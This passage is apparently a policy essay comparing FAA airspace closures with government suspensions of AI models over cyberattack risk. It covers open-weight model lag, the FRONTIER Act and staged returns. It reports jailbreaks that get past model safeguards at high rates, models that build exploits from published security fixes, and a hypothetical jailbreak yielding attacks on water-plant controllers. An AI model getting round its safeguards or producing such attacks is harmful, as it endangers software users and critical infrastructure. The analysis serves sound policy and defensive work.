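Suppose a restriction reaches 90% of dangerous use, 80% of the blocked users switch, and the substitute is 90% as capable. The restriction prevents 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 25% of the harm. If the best substitute is only 20% as capable, it prevents about 76%. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured c or s for a real restriction on an AI model.

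| Invented case | c | s | r | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitute | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Weak substitute | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 76% |
| Close substitute, watertight block | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Weak substitute, leaky block | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 42% |
| Substitute that gives an attacker more help | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −18% |

Blocking half of the dangerous use of a rare ability prevents more harm than completely blocking an ability that is easy to find elsewhere. Officials who concentrate on catching VPN users may therefore be focusing on the wrong problem. They would do better to choose carefully which abilities to restrict, or to restrict the substitutes as well where they can.

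The negative figure in the last row is plausible. An attacker using a restricted model has to get past its safeguards, so a less capable model with hardly any safeguards may be more useful. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The testers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely slowed its tests of other open-weight models. A blocked user who moves to such a model also disappears from the logs of a provider that might have spotted the attack.

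For most airspace hazards, s·r is close to zero because the hazard is tied to a place. A sightseer kept away from a wildfire may well fly somewhere else, so s can be high, but r is nearly zero because an aircraft 20 miles away cannot collide with a tanker over the fire. The formula then reduces to c, and keeping out 95% of would-be intruders removes about 95% of the risk. Security closures are the main exception, because an attacker who can't fly near a president's motorcade might try a different weapon.

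Estimating r for an AI model is difficult, and a general test score is not enough because its points don't measure harm. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) records that on 17 June 2026, in the middle of the suspension, Fable 5 scored 60 on a widely used index of general ability and the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51. The ratio of those scores, 0.85, should therefore not be used as r.

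The right value of r depends on the task. For finding ordinary flaws in a piece of code, r may have been close to 1 in June, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was sound. It was further from 1 for a long attack on a whole network. Taking over AISI's simulated corporate network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February, up to step 11 and then stalled. An attacker who needed all 32 steps would have got little from GLM-5.2 without adding considerable skill of their own.

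The likely value of s is easier to guess. Open-weight models are cheap, so price will not stop anyone from switching. AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated network at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. In September, Mozilla listed an open-weight model that was two index points behind Fable 5 and cost 30% as much.

### How far open-weight models trail

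The value of r also rises as open-weight models improve. Researchers usually measure this improvement as a lag, the time between a hosted model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these levels sooner with models they kept private.

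Open-weight models lag further behind hosted ones in cyberattack skills, the subject of the June dispute. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at the level hosted models reached about half a year earlier.

| Measured by | What they measured | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability of Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |
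| Epoch AI | General ability of leading open-weight models, on average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag in cyber capabilities of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so its measurements suggest the gap has narrowed. Tests with published questions may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can train on similar material. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

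A lag measured this way describes the past, so Kimi K3.1 Pro being 93 days behind does not mean an open-weight model will match today's best hosted model in 93 days. AISI gives the same warning about its own figures, because two hosted models made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026 and open-weight developers might not repeat them as quickly.

Openly available models have at least come close to the strongest closed models at cyberattacks. Fasano and colleagues judged in September that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier, was strong at building complete attacks on its own. The security firm Irregular found that it could finish 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*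 (2026). CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. For the hardest attacks, a restriction on the best hosted models can still deny attackers some capability, but probably for months rather than years.

### Requiring proof that the ability is new

Maldonado concludes from this that before the government restricts a hosted American model, somebody should show that open-weight or foreign systems do not already have the ability in question. Otherwise the restriction adds no security and pushes users towards models that no American authority can patch, monitor or switch off.

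The wording rightly leaves out other American hosted models, because the government can also restrict a rival in San Francisco that sells the same ability. Two of the three models that Anthropic said could find the Amazon flaws, its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were hosted American models within the Commerce Department's reach. Their existence shows that the June order was inconsistent, a complaint the R Street Institute also made about GPT-5.5, but not that a wider order would have been futile. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was better evidence of futility, because its developer was outside American control.

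Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two approaches to such a rule. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government restricts a model only if it materially expands what an adversary could already do. Under a capability-based approach, the government can restrict a model for having a dangerous ability, even if other products on the market already offer it. Nearly every leading model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so this approach could justify restricting almost any of them.

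Hoefer nevertheless takes that approach seriously. A government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, and it may spread before officials prove it is new. Officials may also lack the expertise to judge what the world's other models can do, which makes it tempting to assess only the model under review.

The worry about expertise is probably the easier one to address. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 already compared that model with hosted American ones on the same tests, and AISI does similar work. Testers who keep a set of tasks ready could try the suspected misuse on the best open-weight models within days. They would have to report results for each task, since an attack that only the restricted model can complete might not show up in an average. They should also record how much time and money they spent, because an ability that takes a month of expert work to extract from an open-weight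 model is not available to most attackers.

The objection about delay is harder to answer, but even if an open-weight model will match the restricted ability in six months, defenders could use those months to fix their software. AISI describes the gap between hosted and open-weight models as a preparation period for this reason. Anthropic gave defenders such a period when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

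Companies still have to patch a flaw after it is found. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports from Verizon's annual survey of data breaches that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. A six-month head start is about four times as long, which should be enough for most companies. Fable 5 was offline for nineteen days, less than half the median.

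Patching can also create danger. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users of its Firefox browser. Working backwards from the fixes, the model built attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A person only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments. The most recent attacks also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed.

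The head start therefore helps less if fixes are slow to reach users, since an attacker with an open-weight model can use each published fix to find the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but the quickest attack in the experiment took 12 hours. A hospital that needs weeks to approve an update is exposed for much longer.

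A delay also helps only if defenders can use the time. The June order cut off defenders as well as attackers from Fable 5, so defenders couldn't use it to make fixes. Letting approved defenders use a restricted model, as the government did with Mythos 5 from 26 June, gives them time to make fixes while attackers lack access.

These points support treating Maldonado's test as a strong presumption, with room for an exception. If an attacker can already get the same help from an open-weight model, officials should leave the hosted one running and focus on warning defenders. If open-weight models are still some months behind on that attack, a restriction can be worthwhile, provided officials name the systems they expect defenders to repair in the meantime and those defenders have access to the tools they need.

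## Ending a restriction on time

The FAA usually cancels a disaster TFR when the agency that requested it no longer needs the airspace, or lets the notice expire. But the FAA or Congress can replace a temporary notice with a permanent rule, as they did with some of the best-known flight restrictions in the United States.

### Closures that became permanent

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FAA restricted flights within 25 nautical miles of Washington. It let airlines return in stages, and in December it cut the radius to about 15 nautical miles. In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, it added a much larger outer zone. Pilots flying visually there had to file a flight plan, stay in radio contact and carry a transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar. The FAA also restricted flights around New York and Chicago that year, but lifted those restrictions when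 the national threat level fell.

The FAA's *Washington, DC Metropolitan Area Special Flight Rules Area* (2008) made the Washington flight restrictions permanent from February 2009. The FAA wrote in the rule that NOTAMs are meant to be "short-term measures", but by then pilots had flown under the 2003 notice and its successors for six years.

The restrictions around New York and Chicago depended on a threat level that could go down, but the FAA kept the Washington zones because the capital was a potential target, which will still be true in fifty years. The agency also could not judge whether the zones were still necessary, because other departments were responsible for assessing threats to national security. Congress had tried to force a regular review by requiring the FAA to explain every 60 days why it still needed the outer zone. The FAA admitted that it had not sent those reports, and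 said the Secretary of Homeland Security had briefed Congress instead. The zone stayed in force because Congress had not made it depend on the reports.

An expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious review. The FAA's *Enhanced Security Procedures for Operations at Certain Airports in the Washington, DC* (February 2003) extended special procedures at three small Maryland airports by two years.

Pilots did benefit somewhat from the move to a permanent rule. The FAA had imposed the outer zone without consulting them, but it had to invite comments before making the zone permanent. It received more than 21,000, nearly all of them hostile. Partly in response, it shrank the outer zone in 2007 to a circle of 30 nautical miles, which removed the restriction from some airports. In *D.C. ADIZ becomes federal regulation*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) still objected that a "temporary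 measure" had become law.

The US Congress' *Consolidated Appropriations Resolution, 2003* (2003) told the Secretary of Transportation to maintain the restrictions over stadiums "for a period of 1 year". The year was a minimum, after which the Secretary could loosen the restrictions only by first making a rule, after public comment, that kept security at least as tight. Until then, the Secretary could not spend any money on ending them, so the restrictions continued if officials did nothing. Congress amended the provision a year later, and the FAA still refers to the amended law in its instructions on drone restrictions.

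The 2003 law did not mention Disney, but within weeks the FAA issued notices restricting flights over Disneyland and Walt Disney World. *No-fly zones over Disney parks face new scrutiny* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that at least one Disney lobbyist had pressed for the protection, while defence and counter-terrorism officials apparently had not asked for it. A Disney spokeswoman said at the time that the restrictions would protect visitors' safety and their enjoyment, including by keeping out advertising banners. Ten years later, the head of the FAA testified that the agency would not grant the Disney zones without the law.

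A company that benefits from a restriction has a reason to defend it after the danger has faded. If a government suspended one AI developer's model, rivals that had gained its customers would have a reason to argue that the model was still dangerous.

### The El Paso closure of February 2026

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas, without telling the mayor beforehand. It lifted the closure the next morning, less than eight hours after it began. Airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical evacuation flights had to take other routes, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

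Sean Duffy, the Transportation Secretary, attributed the closure to an incursion by Mexican cartel drones, which he said the FAA and the Defense Department had halted. But two people familiar with the events said the FAA closed the airspace to protect airliners from an anti-drone laser. They said the Pentagon had let US Customs and Border Protection use the laser near Fort Bliss, a neighbouring army base, without coordinating with the FAA. A US official gave NPR a similar account of the laser, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

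The laser is the more convincing explanation. A Homeland Security official had told Congress that the department detected more than 27,000 drones near the southern border in the last six months of 2024, about 150 a day. Yet El Paso's mayor said the city had seen no comparable disruption since 2001, so an ordinary drone incursion is unlikely to explain a ten-day closure. In March, Ding (2026) reported in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* that the use of lasers had led the FAA to close airspace in Texas twice within a month.

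No official has explained why the FAA chose ten days. The agency had planned to discuss the laser with the Defense Department on 20 February, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that the airspace would have reopened the next day. If the meeting was the reason, the FAA based the end date on officials' schedules. The closure may also have been a form of pressure. The New York Times reported that an FAA lawyer had repeatedly warned defence and border officials that the agency would close the airspace unless they stopped using the laser without coordination.

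The FAA set an end date that was far too late, and limited the damage by using its power to cancel the closure early. But people had already acted on the original date. One traveller learned of the ten-day closure by text message at 4 am and was looking for another airport when a second message arrived about the reopening. A company that expected to lose an AI model for ten days might similarly start rebuilding its product around a substitute.

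The public also never learned what had changed overnight to make flying safe. In June, Gabe Vasquez, a congressman from neighbouring New Mexico, was still asking for an official report (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*). The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to tell the responsible committees of Congress, within seven days of the end of an emergency order, how and why it ended.

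### An end condition that someone can test

Most of the hazards for which the FAA closes airspace pass without anyone having to repair anything, but a jailbreak still works a month later unless someone has fixed it. Officials would have good reason to lift a restriction on a model after any of these events:

- The developer repairs the safeguards or removes the dangerous ability.
- Defenders repair the systems that an attacker would have targeted.
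- An open-weight model acquires the same ability, so the restriction no longer keeps it from attackers.
- New evidence shows that officials overestimated the danger.

None of these is as visible as a fire going out, so someone has to test for them. An order should state the test and name who will run it.

The developer also has to be able to pass the test. In the first week of the June shutdown, officials reportedly asked Anthropic for guardrails that nobody could bypass. If no developer can build such guardrails, an order that requires them before it ends is permanent, even if nobody intended it to be.

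A numerical threshold avoids this problem. Suppose an order requires that a published jailbreak succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance that *n* independent attempts would all fail would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 attempts. About 300 attempts without a success would therefore be good evidence that the developer had met the threshold. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, which software can make quickly.

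Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The test should also check that the provider notices repeated attempts and suspends the account. A classifier can block the published wording but miss a close variant, so skilled testers need a fixed number of days to look for such variants.

The developer knows the model best but has a financial interest in the repair passing its test. The officials who ordered the restriction may not want to admit that it was unnecessary. A government testing centre such as CAISI, or an outside group that neither side controls, would be more credible if it had staff ready and full access to the model. In Washington, the FAA ran the restricted zones but could not assess the threat that justified them. Commerce would be in a similar position if it issued an order without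 deciding who would test the repair.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every emergency order to state the criteria for its rescission, meaning its formal withdrawal before it expires. If the developer could remove the imminent risk by fixing something, the order would also have to describe the fix. The Secretary would have to rescind the order once the developer met the criteria, or once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. But Section 8 does not specify who would test the model, so the Secretary would both set the criteria and decide whether the developer had met them.

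### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

Under the July text of the bill, a provisional order would last at most 45 days from the day the Secretary served it. The developer could request a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request.

The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives only the 45-day limit, but the bill has another. If the developer requests a hearing in time, the provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the Secretary's decision, whichever comes first. A developer that requested a hearing immediately could therefore shorten the longest possible order by eight days. The table assumes that the Secretary uses all the time available.

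| Latest possible date | Hearing requested on day 0 | Hearing requested on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision after the hearing | Day 30 | Day 40 |
| Provisional order lapses | Day 37 | Day 45 |
| Final order, issued that same day, lapses | Day 127 | Day 135 |
| First renewal lapses | Day 217 | Day 225 |

The seven-day rule gives the Secretary an odd incentive to put off the decision, because doing so allows more time to prepare the written finding for a final order. If the developer applied on day 0 and the Secretary decided on day 12, the Secretary would have only until day 19 to issue that order. If the developer did not request a hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order once the ten days had passed.

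A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only by making a new finding, based on current facts, before the order lapsed. The bill does not limit the number of renewals. Three could keep a model offline for about a year.

The developer could apply for rescission at any time, and the Secretary would have to answer in writing within 14 days. The Secretary could refuse a repeat application without further review if it contained nothing substantially new, so a developer would benefit from finishing its repair before applying.

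If Lutnick had served a provisional order on 12 June, it could have run until 27 July, or until 19 July if Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day. Fable 5 was back on 1 July, so that single order could have covered the whole nineteen-day suspension without Lutnick making the finding that a final order requires.

The rules on rescission would have made more difference. Anthropic would have known from the first day what it had to fix, and could have applied as soon as its new classifier was ready. But if it had applied after a week and the Secretary had taken the full 14 days to answer, Fable 5 would have stayed offline until day 21, longer than it did. Congress could require a faster answer when a named tester has already confirmed the repair.

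### Whether an order should expire automatically

The Atlantic Council proposes a shorter limit than the FRONTIER Act's. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. The think tank argues that this would have kept the June order from becoming an "open-ended bargaining chip".

The worry about bargaining is reasonable, because each day offline hurt Anthropic's business while Commerce could wait, and the company eventually agreed to more than a repair, including coordination with the government on future models. But a 30-day limit would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because the order would have expired on 12 July, eleven days after the model returned. The limit might still have strengthened Anthropic's position, since the company could have refused unrelated demands and waited for a known date. It is hard to say how much this would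 have helped, because customers can switch to a rival during a month offline. The FAA may have used the El Paso closure as leverage even though that closure had an end date.

A stronger argument for automatic expiry is that it keeps restrictions from continuing by default. Without it, a restriction lasts until someone acts to end it, and an official who lifts one too early risks far more blame than one who leaves it in place. The FAA could skip its reports on the Washington zone because the zone stayed in force without them. If the zone had lapsed whenever a report was late, officials would have had to justify it six times a year or let pilots back in.

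The main objection to a deadline is that a model may return to service before it is safe. If the FAA reopens airspace too soon, it can usually issue another notice within minutes, but nobody can retrieve attack code that a model has already given out. A repair may also take longer than a month. Boeing needed far longer to get the 737 MAX back into service, and regulators would have been wrong to let it fly again just because a deadline had passed. A developer that knows when an order will end may wait instead of paying for a repair, and attackers who see a published end date will know when to try again.

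The FRONTIER Act could make a missed deadline serious. The Secretary could issue a final order only while a provisional order was in force, and could not issue a second provisional order against the same use of the model unless the facts had materially changed. If Commerce finished the final order a day late, the model could return to use unrepaired. Since Section 8 would be the only route for restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary might have no power to restrict it again until the facts materially changed. A failed test of the developer's repair might count as such a change, but the bill does not say so.

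The rule against repeated provisional orders usefully prevents the Secretary from avoiding a final finding by issuing one 45-day order after another. Congress could keep the rule but allow a single extension of about a week while a named tester finished its work. It could also pause the order's time limit whenever a developer refused to give the tester access, so that the developer would gain nothing by stalling.

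The conditions for renewal matter as much as the number of days. Read literally, the Atlantic Council's demand for new evidence could end the restriction on a model that nobody had repaired, because an unchanged jailbreak may produce no new evidence. The FRONTIER Act's "new finding" could make renewal too easy, since a Secretary might repeat the old evidence and state that it still holds. A better rule would let the government renew an order only if the model had failed the stated test within, for example, the previous ten days. A recent failure would count as new evidence even if the jailbreak was old. If officials did not run the test in that period, the order would expire.

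Such a rule would make the choice between 30 and 45 days matter less. Thirty days seems better for a hosted model that many businesses use, because testers can check a repair in days and the government could renew the order if the repair failed.

### Returning a model in stages

Officials can restore service in stages. Airlines returned to Washington gradually after September 2001, and in June 2026 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before the public regained access to Fable 5.

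Model A, the hypothetical model discussed earlier, has a public jailbreak that produces attacks on water-plant controllers. In this example, the developer's temporary filter has failed and Commerce has suspended the whole model. The table shows one way the suspension could be lifted, with illustrative thresholds.

| Stage | Who may use what | Evidence required first | Reason to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
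| Vetted users | Listed water utilities, controller manufacturers and government testers may use the whole model | Each organisation has named its accounts and its work, and the provider has shown that it can cut off any account within an hour | An account's activity does not match its stated work |
| Limited capability | Everyone may use the model, but it refuses all requests for code for industrial controllers | The filter stops at least 95% of the government's test requests and at most 0.1% of ordinary coding requests | Someone finds a reliable way past the filter |
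| Full service | Everyone may use the model, with a new classifier in place of the broad filter | The published jailbreak fails 300 times in a row, and skilled testers find no equally serious variant in five days | A new jailbreak produces the same attacks |

Each stage of lifting the restriction requires different evidence because it relies on a different protection. Vetted users can have access before the developer has fixed the model, because the protection comes from knowing who they are. In the next stage anyone can sign up, so the filter has to stop misuse by people the developer hasn't vetted. Full service also requires a classifier that can distinguish attacks from ordinary engineering.

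Officials should not treat a month without misuse by vetted users as evidence that the model is ready for the public. Water utilities were unlikely to attack their own systems, so the absence of misuse shows only that the provider chose its users well and kept their accounts secure. The vetted users can help end the restriction by using the model to find and repair flaws in their controllers. If they fix the flaws that Model A can exploit, Commerce could restore full service even with an imperfect classifier.

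A staged return can stall partway. The FAA shrank both Washington zones and then made what was left permanent. According to the Atlantic Council, when Commerce lifted the June controls, Anthropic had agreed to limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, under terms the two sides negotiated privately. Each stage should have its own end date and its own test for moving to the next. Otherwise, partial access could become permanent because nobody is responsible for reviewing it.

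The FRONTIER Act would make some staged returns compulsory. The Secretary would have to rescind an order "in whole or in part" as soon as that whole or part was no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. If Model A's filter passed its test on day 12, Commerce would have to let the public use the model for everything outside the blocked subject, even if the developer needed another month to finish the new classifier.
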